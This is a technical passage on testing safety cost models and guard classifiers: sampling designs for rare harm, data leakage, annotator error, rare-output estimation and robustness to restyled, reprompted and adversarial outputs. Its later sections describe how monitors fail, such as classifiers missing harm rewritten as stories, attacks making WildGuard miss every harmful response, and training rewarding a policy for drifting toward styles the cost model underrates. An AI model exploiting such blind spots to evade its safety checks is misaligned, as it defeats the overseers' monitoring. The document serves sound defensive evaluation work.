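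## Building a labelled sample with enough rare harm

To measure a miss rate, testers need harmful responses with human labels. Successful training makes these responses scarce, so a random sample of the policy's outputs may contain hardly any. Testers can instead label a larger share of the responses that are more likely to be harmful, then correct the estimates for the uneven sampling.

### What a random sample can show

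If a share $\beta$ of responses is harmful, a random sample of $n$ responses contains $n\beta$ harmful ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is $(1-\beta)^n$. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 4,400 has a 64% chance of containing none.

An empty sample still puts an upper limit on the base rate. The usual 95% limit is the value of $\beta$ at which an empty sample would have only a 5% chance:

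$$(1-\beta)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-\beta)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\beta\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-\beta)\approx-\beta$, which holds when $\beta$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, because zero harmful cases in $n$ labels gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$. For example, 3,000 labels with no harmful cases give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the base rate. Within that bound, a policy that writes a million responses a day could still produce 1,000 harmful ones. A sample with no harmful cases also can't show whether the cost model would catch them.

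### Sampling by score band

A tester can sort the outputs into bands by cost score and label a different fraction of each. Suppose band $b$ holds $N_b$ outputs, and the tester labels $n_b$ of them at random and finds $h_b$ harmful. The estimated number of harmful outputs overall is

$$\hat H=\sum_b \frac{N_b}{n_b}\,h_b.$$

The reweighting step counts each labelled output $N_b/n_b$ times, once for itself and the rest for the unlabelled outputs it represents. In the following invented example, a policy has produced 100,000 outputs and the tester can label 4,400 of them.

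| Cost score | Outputs | Labels | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 500 | 500 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Just below zero | 4,500 | 900 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Further below zero | 95,000 | 3,000 | 31.7 | 0 | 0 (up to about 95) |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,400 | | 318 | 390 |

The cost model catches 300 of an estimated 390 harmful outputs, a recall of 77%. If the lowest band holds as many harmful outputs as the rule of three allows, recall is 300/485, or 62%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 300/318, or 94%, which is too high because the tester labelled every output above zero but only a small fraction of those below.

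A uniform sample of the same size, 4,400 labels, would contain about 17 harmful outputs, perhaps 13 above zero and 4 below. With 13 out of 17, the 95% interval for recall is 50% to 93%. The banded sample contains 318 harmful outputs, and its count of 300 above zero has no sampling error. The middle band is less certain, because finding 18 harmful outputs in 900 is compatible with about 53 to 141 in the whole band. Recall would fall to 56% if the number of harmful outputs in both lower bands were at its upper limit, which is unlikely.

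The design is weakest in the lowest band. A single harmful output found there would represent about 32 and cut the estimated recall to 71%. Lowering the upper limit on harmful outputs in the band from 95 to 10 would take 28,500 labels without a harmful case. The uniform sample would put more labels in this band, about 4,180, and give a slightly lower upper limit. The worst errors also collect in this band, because training favours harmful responses that the cost model scores as very safe.

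A second signal can help search this band. If a separate safety classifier flags 1,000 of the 95,000 outputs, the tester can put those in their own band, label them all and sample from the rest. The weights stay valid for any signal as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so a poor signal wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate. The same weights apply to the signed error, the Brier score and any other average over outputs. Testers should set the bands before seeing any labels and hide the scores from the annotators.

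### Labelling only one side of zero

Most of the harm that anyone finds is in the 500 outputs above zero, but labelling only those outputs measures just the precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful (60% in the example). It doesn't measure how many harmful outputs were missed, because the other 99,500 could include 90 harmful ones or 9,000.

A tester who labels only the outputs that pass learns that there are about 90 misses, but can't calculate the miss rate without knowing how many flagged outputs are harmful. The rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all 500 flagged outputs are harmful, to 100%, if none are.

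| Labels cover | Rates the tester can compute | Rates the tester can't compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only outputs above zero | Precision | Miss rate, false omission rate, base rate, exact false alarm rate |
| Only outputs at or below zero | False omission rate | Miss rate, precision, base rate, false alarm rate |
| A random sample from each side | All of these | None |

When harm is rare, the false alarm rate in the first row can be estimated closely from the flagged outputs alone. 200 harmless flagged outputs among almost 100,000 harmless ones is about 0.2%. The miss rate can't be estimated this way, and labelling a small sample of the passed outputs doesn't help much. If the tester labels 300 of the 99,500 passed outputs and finds no harm, there could still be 995 misses, and recall could be as low as 23%.

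Selecting outputs with a different model causes the same bias. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which tests separate safety classifiers, collected human labels only for outputs that an automatic judge had flagged, because most of the rest were refusals or irrelevant text. Such a sample excludes any harm the judge missed, so a miss rate computed on it covers only harm the judge detected.

### Keeping test data apart from training data

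A cost model can do well on a test because it has already trained on nearly the same text. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct pairs of prompt and response, which came from only 16,851 prompts. If each pair had three labels and a tester set aside a random 10% of the labels, about 99% of the test items would also be in the training data with another annotator's label. Splitting by pair removes these duplicates, but each prompt has about six answers on average, and these can still fall on both sides of the split. The split therefore has to be by prompt, with close rewordings of a prompt kept on the same side.

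Dai and colleagues built their evaluation set from prompts written for each of the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had excluded from training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers. Holding out a random tenth of red-team prompts tests new examples of known attacks. To test an unfamiliar kind of attack, developers have to hold out a whole family of attacks from training, such as every prompt that uses role-play or every prompt written in code.

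The same applies to the models that write the responses. Alpaca-7B wrote all the responses in the first BeaverTails release, and a cost model trained on them could learn Alpaca-7B's phrasing along with the harm. Testers can check for this by keeping every response from at least one other model out of training and testing the cost model on those responses.

Public test sets also contain far more harm than a trained policy produces. In the larger BeaverTails release, 55% of the labels are "unsafe". A cost model that misses 14% of harmful responses and flags 14% of harmless ones would have a precision of 88% on such data. With the same error rates but the 0.39% base rate from the example above, its precision would be about 2%. Testers can reuse a miss rate from another dataset if the harmful responses are similar, but they have to recompute precision for each base rate.

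### How far annotators agree

The 66.53% agreement on safety in the original safe RLHF work probably describes rankings, since Dai and colleagues compare it with agreement on overall preferences. Ji and colleagues used the same two-stage procedure, and their annotators agreed on 81.68% of harmful-or-harmless labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness rankings. The first figure is relevant to a miss rate and the second to ranking accuracy. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, reports about 74% agreement among 12 annotators who labelled whole dialogues.

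A simple model turns agreement into an error rate. Suppose every response has one right label and each annotator gets it wrong independently with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement}=(1-e)^2+e^2.$$

Agreement of 81.68% corresponds to an error rate of about 10%, so even a perfect cost model would match a single annotator's labels only about 90% of the time.

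Errors at that rate would ruin a search for rare harm, because 3,000 harmless outputs would yield 300 false reports. Annotators make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so obvious refusals would yield far fewer. But even if annotators wrongly call only one in 500 harmless outputs harmful, the lowest band in the example yields 6 false reports. After weighting, these count as 190 harmful outputs, and the estimated recall drops from 77% to 52%. Several people should therefore recheck every harmful label from a heavily weighted band. Missed harmful outputs have less effect on the upper limit. If annotators recognise 90% of harmful outputs, the limit for the lowest band rises from 95 to about 106.

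Annotators are likely to disagree most about responses that score just below zero, where the cost model's classification is uncertain. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a new set of human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. The new labels reversed the original harmful-or-harmless label for 27.5% of the prompts. The new annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The set covers prompts rather than responses, and its creators chose difficult ones, so these figures are a reason for caution about borderline cases and not an estimate for typical outputs. An evaluation can handle such cases by reporting recall separately for responses that every annotator labels harmful and for those that only a majority does.

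*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that combining human and AI annotation significantly improved the consistency of labels. *Aegis2.0* went further and, when people had voted a dialogue unsafe, used a jury of language models to decide whether the response was harmful or a refusal. This may be a sensible way to save labour on training data, but it is risky in a test. If the jury has the same blind spots as the cost model, the reference labels will also mark as harmless the harmful responses that the cost model misses.

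### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Some outputs are too rare to capture with any labelling budget. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate a probability far below $1/n$ from about $n$ samples. At such low probabilities, a random sample almost always contains no instances of the output, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a far lower one.

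Their more successful approach was importance sampling. Instead of sampling from the original distribution $p$, the method samples from another distribution $q$ that makes the rare event $A$ more common, and corrects with weights:

$$\Pr_p(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\in A]\right].$$

If $x$ has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and one in a hundred under $q$, it counts as 1/10,000 of an event.

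Wu and Hilton estimated how often random inputs would make small transformers output a particular token. The true probabilities, which they found with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They compared methods that could each run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail. Both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four kinds of input, then tested them unchanged on four others and found similar results. But the models had at most four layers, and the rare event was always the output of a single token.

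Importance sampling can also return zero if the search finds no input that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu avoid many of these failures by splitting a rare event into more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, their method keeps the internal activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, varies the copies slightly and raises the threshold for the next step. It then multiplies the estimated chances to get the final probability. The method relies on a fitted model of normal activations, so errors in that fit carry over to the estimate.

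In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole harmful responses. They obtained $q$ by steering, or adding a vector to the model's activations as it generates text. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. Stronger steering produces more harm but moves the model further from the original, which makes the importance weights vary widely. They therefore blended the steered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, and searched for the settings that gave the least variable estimates.

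Their results show that testing one response per prompt can miss harmful answers that appear with more sampling. On 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token. When they drew 10,000 random responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from this kind of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

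The prompt's wording mattered even more. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases, the chance was 19%. A tester with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from varying the prompts than from sampling one prompt many times.

The next step is to extend the results from the tested prompts to the much larger number that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores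 and extend it to predict the highest score in a larger set of prompts.

The forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability that any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the harmful output. It was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The forecast also assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which is false when an attacker adapts to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on the method and makes the same assumption.

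For testing a cost model, these methods share a larger limitation: an automatic rule or a learned score defines the rare event. If the cost model supplies that score, the result is the probability of outputs that the cost model already recognises as harmful. Its misses don't count. The weights can still be useful if people label the sampled responses. With $w_i=p(x_i)/q(x_i)$ and $y_i$ the human label,

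$$\text{miss rate}\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i\le 0]}{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}.$$

This is score-band reweighting with a separate weight for each response. It works well only if the steered model produces the same kinds of harm as the policy. If the policy produces a kind of harm that the steered model almost never does, the sample will usually contain no examples of it, and any that do appear will have very large weights.

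*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence by sampling only from the original model. The method generates many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies texts in the promising groups, drops some from crowded ones and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the finished responses that meet the definition, and it is unbiased however the method groups the texts.

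The grouping affects precision. For toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, grouping by a learned toxicity score alone was less efficient than random sampling, because a story's opening words rarely show whether it will become toxic. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by the score needed about half as many samples as random sampling. Individual runs were still noisy, and the spread across 40 runs was larger than the estimate itself.

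The main advantage for testing cost models is that the definition of harm can change after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused their saved stories, the errors for the widest definition were between 1% and 14%, compared with around 60% for two methods that sample from a modified distribution. Using human labels also changes the definition, so people could label the finished responses from a run guided by the cost model, and the estimate would stay unbiased. Harm that neither the score nor the activations predict would still get few samples, and those samples would carry large weights.

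## Testing on adversarial, restyled and unfamiliar outputs

A miss rate applies only to the set of outputs it was measured on. A cost model that misses 5% of the harmful answers to ordinary prompts may miss far more when the answers read like stories, come from another model or result from an attack. Comparing miss rates on two such sets rarely shows what caused the gap, because the sets usually differ in several ways, including how serious the harm is.

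### Changing one thing at a time

In a cleaner test, the tester takes responses that have human labels and changes one feature of each while keeping its harmfulness the same. The feature can be the style, the vocabulary, the prompt, the model that wrote the response or the attack that produced it. People label the changed versions without seeing the old labels, and the tester drops any pair whose labels differ. Any difference in the miss rate or false alarm rate between the original and changed versions then comes from that feature or from chance.

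Pairs also save labels. Among $N^{+}$ harmful responses, let $a$ be the number that the cost model catches in the original version and misses in the changed one, and let $b$ be the number for which the reverse happens. Then

$$\Delta\,\text{miss rate}=\frac{a-b}{N^{+}}.$$

Responses that get the same verdict both times cancel out, so only the $a+b$ responses that flipped add noise. A cost model also allows a second measurement, the average change in score between each response $y_i$ and its changed version $y_i'$:

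$$\Delta C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[C(y_i')-C(y_i)\big].$$

The average change in score when answers are restyled should be close to zero. If rewriting answers as stories lowers their scores by 2 points on average, a policy that learns to tell stories lowers the expected cost used in the constraint by 2 points without becoming any safer.

Testers can make pairs that differ only in style, vocabulary or prompt. A different model or attack produces different text, so testers have to match those responses by topic and severity.

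Published tests vary in how well they meet this standard, and most examine separate safety classifiers. Only Pandit and colleagues tested cost models built for use in training. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) and *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested safety judges. Liu and colleagues tested guard models, as did *Safety Reconstructed*.

| Study | Models tested | What changes | Is harmfulness held fixed? |
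|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | 2 cost models | The cost model | Yes, both score the same responses |
| Eiras and colleagues | 4 classifiers | Style | Yes, checked with new human labels |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | 13 classifiers | The prompt, in one of its tests | Yes, the response stays the same |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 classifiers | The model that wrote the response | No |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 4 classifiers | Attack and source model | Partly, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs |

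### A cost model that flags nearly everything

Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from their own test set and generated answers with two policies, one trained by safe RLHF and one by their method, CS-RLHF. The cost models from both methods scored all the answers, and human experts judged them.

| Policy | Cost model | Scored as safe | People agreed | People called harmful | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
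| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 | 91.5% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 72 | 90.8% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 | 94.3% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 56 | 93.8% |

The safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 of its own policy's 1,000 responses, while the other cost model passed 786. The last column, which the paper calls precision, is nearly the same for both. It is a poor measure of how many harmful responses a cost model misses, because one that passes eight times as many responses with the same precision also passes about eight times as many harmful ones.

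The table gives human verdicts only for responses that a cost model passed, so it doesn't include the miss rates. But both cost models scored the same responses, so the verdicts put limits on those rates. People judged 714 of the safe RLHF policy's 1,000 responses safe and 72 harmful, which leaves 214 without a verdict. The full set therefore contains 714 to 928 safe responses and 72 to 286 harmful ones.

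| Cost model, on the safe RLHF policy's responses | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 88% to 91% | 3% to 11% |
| CS-RLHF | 0% to 23% | 25% to 100% |

Whatever the true totals, the CS-RLHF cost model missed nine times as many harmful responses (72 against 8). Pandit and colleagues describe it as about eight times as efficient at identifying unsafe responses, but that figure matches the ratio of responses passed (786 to 94), which does not measure how well the model finds harm. Their cost model is clearly better at recognising harmless answers, but a developer who needs a low miss rate would have reason to hesitate before using it.

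The choice of labels helps the CS-RLHF cost model too. Its 2,500 training examples and the test prompts come from one collection, which the same small team labelled, so the test resembles its training data but not the other model's. Under the team's rule, a response is unsafe if it contains anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent, though their annotation guide is looser and lets educational content count as safe. Dai and colleagues' annotators used 14 categories, some of which, such as hate speech, need not help anyone do anything. Some disagreements may therefore come from different definitions of harm. But a strict rule should lead to more responses labelled harmful, so it is unlikely to explain the false alarms, of which there were at least 628.

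### The conflict with the original accuracy figures

A second comparison used 1,000 examples from the test split of the Safe RLHF data, which should suit the safe RLHF cost model. The model flagged all 534 harmful responses and 422 of the 466 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of 95.62% in the first round of training, 84.54% and 85.88% in the later rounds, and 85.83% for the unified cost model. These figures can't all come from the same model, scored in the same way on the same kind of data.

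Pandit and colleagues may have used a different released version or formatted the text differently. The errors also look like those of a cost model whose scores are all too high by a constant, which would remove the misses and add many false alarms without changing the ranking. If so, subtracting the constant would restore most of the accuracy. A plot of the scores for each label would show whether this happened. The responses came from a policy trained to keep this cost model's average score under a limit, so it is odd that 906 of 1,000 scored above zero, although difficult prompts may explain some of that.

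The CS-RLHF cost model, retrained on the Safe RLHF training split, was right on 97.0% of the same examples. That is surprisingly high, because the agreement between BeaverTails annotators implied that even a perfect cost model would match one person's labels only about 90% of the time. The labels here may be more consistent, or the two splits may share prompts.

Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms on pairwise training. In their example, a very safe response has a fixed score of $C_1=-0.9$, and a second response, also labelled safe but slightly more harmful, has a score $C_2$. They set $N$ comparisons between the two against $K$ safety labels:

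$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K}=\sigma(C_2)\,\big(1+e^{C_2-C_1}\big).$$

At $C_2=+0.1$, the right-hand side is about 2. Five responses make ten pairs, or two per response, so in the example five responses are enough to push a safe one above zero.

In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, however, every comparison has its own labels, so $K$ equals $N$ and the solution is $C_2=C_1/2=-0.45$ for any $N$. The pairwise term moves the safe response's cost toward zero but not past it, so it doesn't explain the false alarms.

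### XSTest and the effect on training

XSTest is a public benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues had both policies answer them and computed a score for each cost model:

$$0.7\times\frac{\text{correct non-refusals}}{250}+0.3\times\frac{\text{correct refusals}}{200}.$$

On the safe RLHF policy's answers, the safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07, the CS-RLHF cost model 0.91 and the human judges 0.89. On the CS-RLHF policy's answers, the safe RLHF cost model scored 0.32, the CS-RLHF cost model 0.96 and the human judges 0.92.

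The paper describes the second count as the number of unsafe prompts correctly identified, but the safe RLHF cost model scored only 14 of 200, which is unlikely for a model that flags nearly everything. The count makes more sense as the number of answers to harmful prompts that the cost model accepted as safe refusals. On this reading, people accepted 179 of the safe RLHF policy's answers and the CS-RLHF cost model accepted 187, including at least eight that people rejected. A cost model that accepted every answer would get a perfect score, so scoring above people is a sign of leniency rather than better judgment. The XSTest results do confirm that the safe RLHF cost model raised many false alarms in this setup.

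The strongest evidence for the CS-RLHF cost model comes from an experiment in which Pandit and colleagues trained four policies, one for each combination of cost model and method of enforcing the limit. Human evaluators judged the results.

| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
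| CS-RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing only the cost model raised the share of safe responses by 11 percentage points under the multiplier and by 23 under the fixed penalty. The cost model with far fewer misses produced the less safe policy, plausibly because penalising almost every answer gives the policy little guidance toward the harmless ones. The evaluation prompts again came from the CS-RLHF collection, which probably enlarged the gap.

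### Changing only the style

Eiras and colleagues ran the one-change test properly. They started with 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, half of them judged harmful by a majority of three annotators. A language model, instructed to keep the meaning and keywords, rewrote each response three times, as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the old ones for 99% of the news reports and for all the lists and stories.

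Four classifiers then judged every version: Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's Llama Guard 3, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and the classifier released with HarmBench, the set of adversarial prompts.

| Classifier | Miss rate, original | List | News | Story | False alarm rate, original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
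| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories. The sample is small, but the responses are paired, so at least 12 must have gone from caught to missed. In the least favourable case, 18 changed that way and 6 changed back, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's rise from 1 miss to 6 is weaker evidence, because even if five responses went from caught to missed and none changed back, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

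Three of the four classifiers also raised fewer false alarms on stories. The style seems to have made them less likely to flag any output, harmful or not. In a cost model, this effect would appear as a negative $\Delta C$, and training would reward a policy for drifting toward narrative. Llama Guard 3 changed in the opposite direction, so one model's sensitivity to style is weak evidence about another's.

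The binary labels in this design don't capture differences in severity. A story about breaking into a government agency can still be harmful but less useful as a manual, so a graded cost score could reasonably fall. Anyone repeating the test on a cost model should also ask annotators to grade severity.

Eiras and colleagues also tried to deceive the classifiers, which worsened their performance more than restyling did. WildGuard, the most accurate classifier at the start, missed all 50 harmful responses.

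### Changing only the prompt or the vocabulary

A cost model scores a response together with its prompt, so a harmful request can raise the score of a harmless reply. *Safety Reconstructed* tested guard models for this effect on 250 matched pairs, each with the same safe response attached to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. A model that classifies the response should give it the same label both times.

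| Classifier | Rise in share flagged when only the prompt changes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 points |
| WildGuard | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | 14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6.0 |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 |

The two classifiers at the bottom use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, which avoids most of the problem. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text of the response.

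In a starker test, Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, which left no content to judge. Three versions of Llama Guard rated these blank responses as safe with an average probability of about 62% to 63% after safe prompts, but only 16% to 29% after unsafe ones.

This test would transfer easily to cost models. If a harmful prompt adds the same amount to every response's score, refusals still score below compliant answers, and training still favours refusals. But the average cost rises, so the multiplier $\lambda$ changes with the mix of prompts as well as with the policy's behaviour. If the prompt dominates the score so much that refusals and compliant answers score about the same, the cost model also can no longer separate them. Testers should use responses whose meaning doesn't depend on the question, since "Yes, that would work" can be harmless after one prompt and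 harmful after another.

Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers on about 600 responses paired with the plain harmful requests, and on largely the same responses paired with the attack prompts that elicited them. The average expected calibration error (ECE) for judging responses was almost the same in both tests, at 19.8% with the plain requests and 20.3% with the attack prompts. Individual classifiers varied more, with one's error rising by 12 points under the attack prompts and another's falling by more than 6. The six classifiers that can also judge prompts were much worse calibrated when judging the attack prompts themselves, with an average ECE of 50.8%.

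Pandit and colleagues suspect vocabulary more than any other feature. In their example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The safe RLHF cost model scored it +0.80, which implies a 69% chance of harm. Such examples suggest that the model reacts to words like "lockpick", but they don't prove it, because there is no version of the answer without the word to compare against.

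*Safety Reconstructed* comes closer for guard models, testing them on harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words. Granite Guardian, IBM's classifier, wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word, 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three, or 2, 6 and 12 of the 113 prompts in each group. Every other classifier had four or fewer false alarms in each group, too few to establish a trend.

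A model can easily get a low false alarm rate on such prompts by flagging very little. On another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, the largest ShieldGemma was right 98.0% of the time, the best result in the paper. On the six sets that contained harm, its average F1, which combines recall and precision, was 35.7%, the second worst, compared with 84.9% for LLaDA-Guard.

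### Responses from unfamiliar models

The cost model in safe RLHF learns from the responses of a few closely related policies. To test guard models on responses from a wider range of language models, Liu and colleagues grouped responses to attack prompts by the language model that wrote them. Ten of these language models had enough responses to include.

ECE varied widely depending on which of the ten models wrote the responses. For a HarmBench classifier based on Mistral, it was 3.0% on responses from Qwen and 30.1% on responses from Solar. For Llama Guard 2, it ranged from 5.8% on Qwen to 39.4% on Zephyr. Liu and colleagues suspect that guard models trained on one model's responses generalise less well. Consistent with this, the HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard, which were trained on more varied responses, had higher F1 scores on most of the ten.

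The ECE estimates are imprecise because each language model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, which the calculation divides among up to 15 bins. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 10% by chance alone if it were tested on 40 responses, split evenly among five bins with confidence levels of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 97%. The difference between an ECE of 6% and one of 39% is too large to dismiss as chance, but a difference like that between 15% and 22% could easily be noise.

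F1 also depends on precision, and therefore on the base rate of harmful responses. It tends to be lower on responses from a language model that refuses most requests, even if the classifier recognises harm equally well. Most of the classifiers had their worst F1 on responses from Llama 2. A miss rate on responses of similar severity would separate a classifier's weakness from the effect of the language model's refusals.

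Calibration figures are also hard to compare between papers. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, 10.91% for WildGuard and 13.84% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Next to the best response average that Liu and colleagues found two years earlier, 11.4%, this looks like progress. But the two papers disagree about the same classifiers on the same benchmarks:

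| Classifier and benchmark | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, XSTest prompts | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat prompts | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| WildGuard, OpenAI moderation prompts | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, Safe RLHF responses | 23.3% | 6.0% |

The later paper kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, which partly explains the difference in the last row. The differences in the other rows probably come from how each team formatted the text, extracted probabilities or chose bins, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

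Even in *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard's calibration lead comes from judging prompts. On the three sets of responses, its ECE averages 7.0%, compared with 6.9% for WildGuard and 6.5% for the larger Granite Guardian. LLaDA-Guard therefore has no calibration advantage in scoring responses, the task that resembles a cost model's.

### Outputs of adversarial attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most human labels of these studies, 6,642, and the most discouraging results. It tested five attack methods on four open language models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People graded the outputs from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as harmful. A check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful.

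The four classifiers performed little better than chance on average on a subset of 2,746 outputs, which had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each attack and language model. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. It had correctly labeled 83% of the original responses that Eiras and colleagues used.

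Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For one classifier, JailJudge, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (chance is 0.5), depending on the attack. Correcting the zero point of a cost model with results like these would not be enough, because its ranking would be wrong too.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harmfulness. The grades measure whether the language model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work still count as harmful, and so does partial help with heavy disclaimers. A classifier that detects usable information would disagree with many of these labels even when it is correct by its own definition.

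The selection of outputs matters more. People labelled only the outputs that the automatic judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and most of those flags were wrong. Of the flagged outputs, 5,205 were harmless and 1,437 were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages and reports 78% as harmful.) This selection removed most of the obvious refusals, which almost any classifier gets right. The remaining harmless outputs were ones StrongREJECT had misclassified, and similar judges tend to fail on the same text.

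An invented example shows how much this can distort the rates. Suppose 300 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and judge A flags 250 of them along with 900 harmless ones. Judge B flags 240 of the 300 harmful outputs and 500 of the 9,700 harmless ones, so its true miss rate is 20% and its true false alarm rate is about 5%. If B's verdicts overlap heavily with A's, B might flag 225 of the 250 harmful outputs that A flagged and 450 of the 900 harmless ones. A tester who labels only what A flagged would then measure a miss rate of 10%, half the true rate, and a false alarm rate of 50%, about ten times the true rate. The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is therefore a fair description of hard cases but a poor estimate for attack outputs in general, where the miss rate could be higher than the paper suggests.

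The same data show that agreement between classifiers is weak evidence that they are right. For several of the 100 requests, the four classifiers were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of them were each right on 51% to 59% of all outputs, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that every other classifier got wrong. If their errors were independent, each classifier's two accuracy rates would be about the same.

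One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* draws up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. It could look like the strongest attack by the usual measure, but in one comparison it came last after the paper corrected for false positives. The search for high harm scores had selected harmless outputs that the judge wrongly rated as harmful. Safe RLHF searches for responses with low cost scores, so the corresponding error would be selecting harmful outputs that look safe. The study can't measure that error because people never saw the outputs that StrongREJECT rated harmless. To look for it in a cost model, testers would have to run the attacks and have people label the outputs with the lowest cost scores.

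## Repeating the test as the policy is trained

Training changes how often a policy gives each response, so a cost model's average error can change even if every response keeps its score. Suppose a policy uses a certain style once in 1,000 responses, and the cost model underestimates the harm of that style by 8 points but is right about everything else. The average signed error is −0.008, and a test on 1,000 responses will include about one example of the style. If training raises the style to 30% of responses, the average error becomes −2.4.

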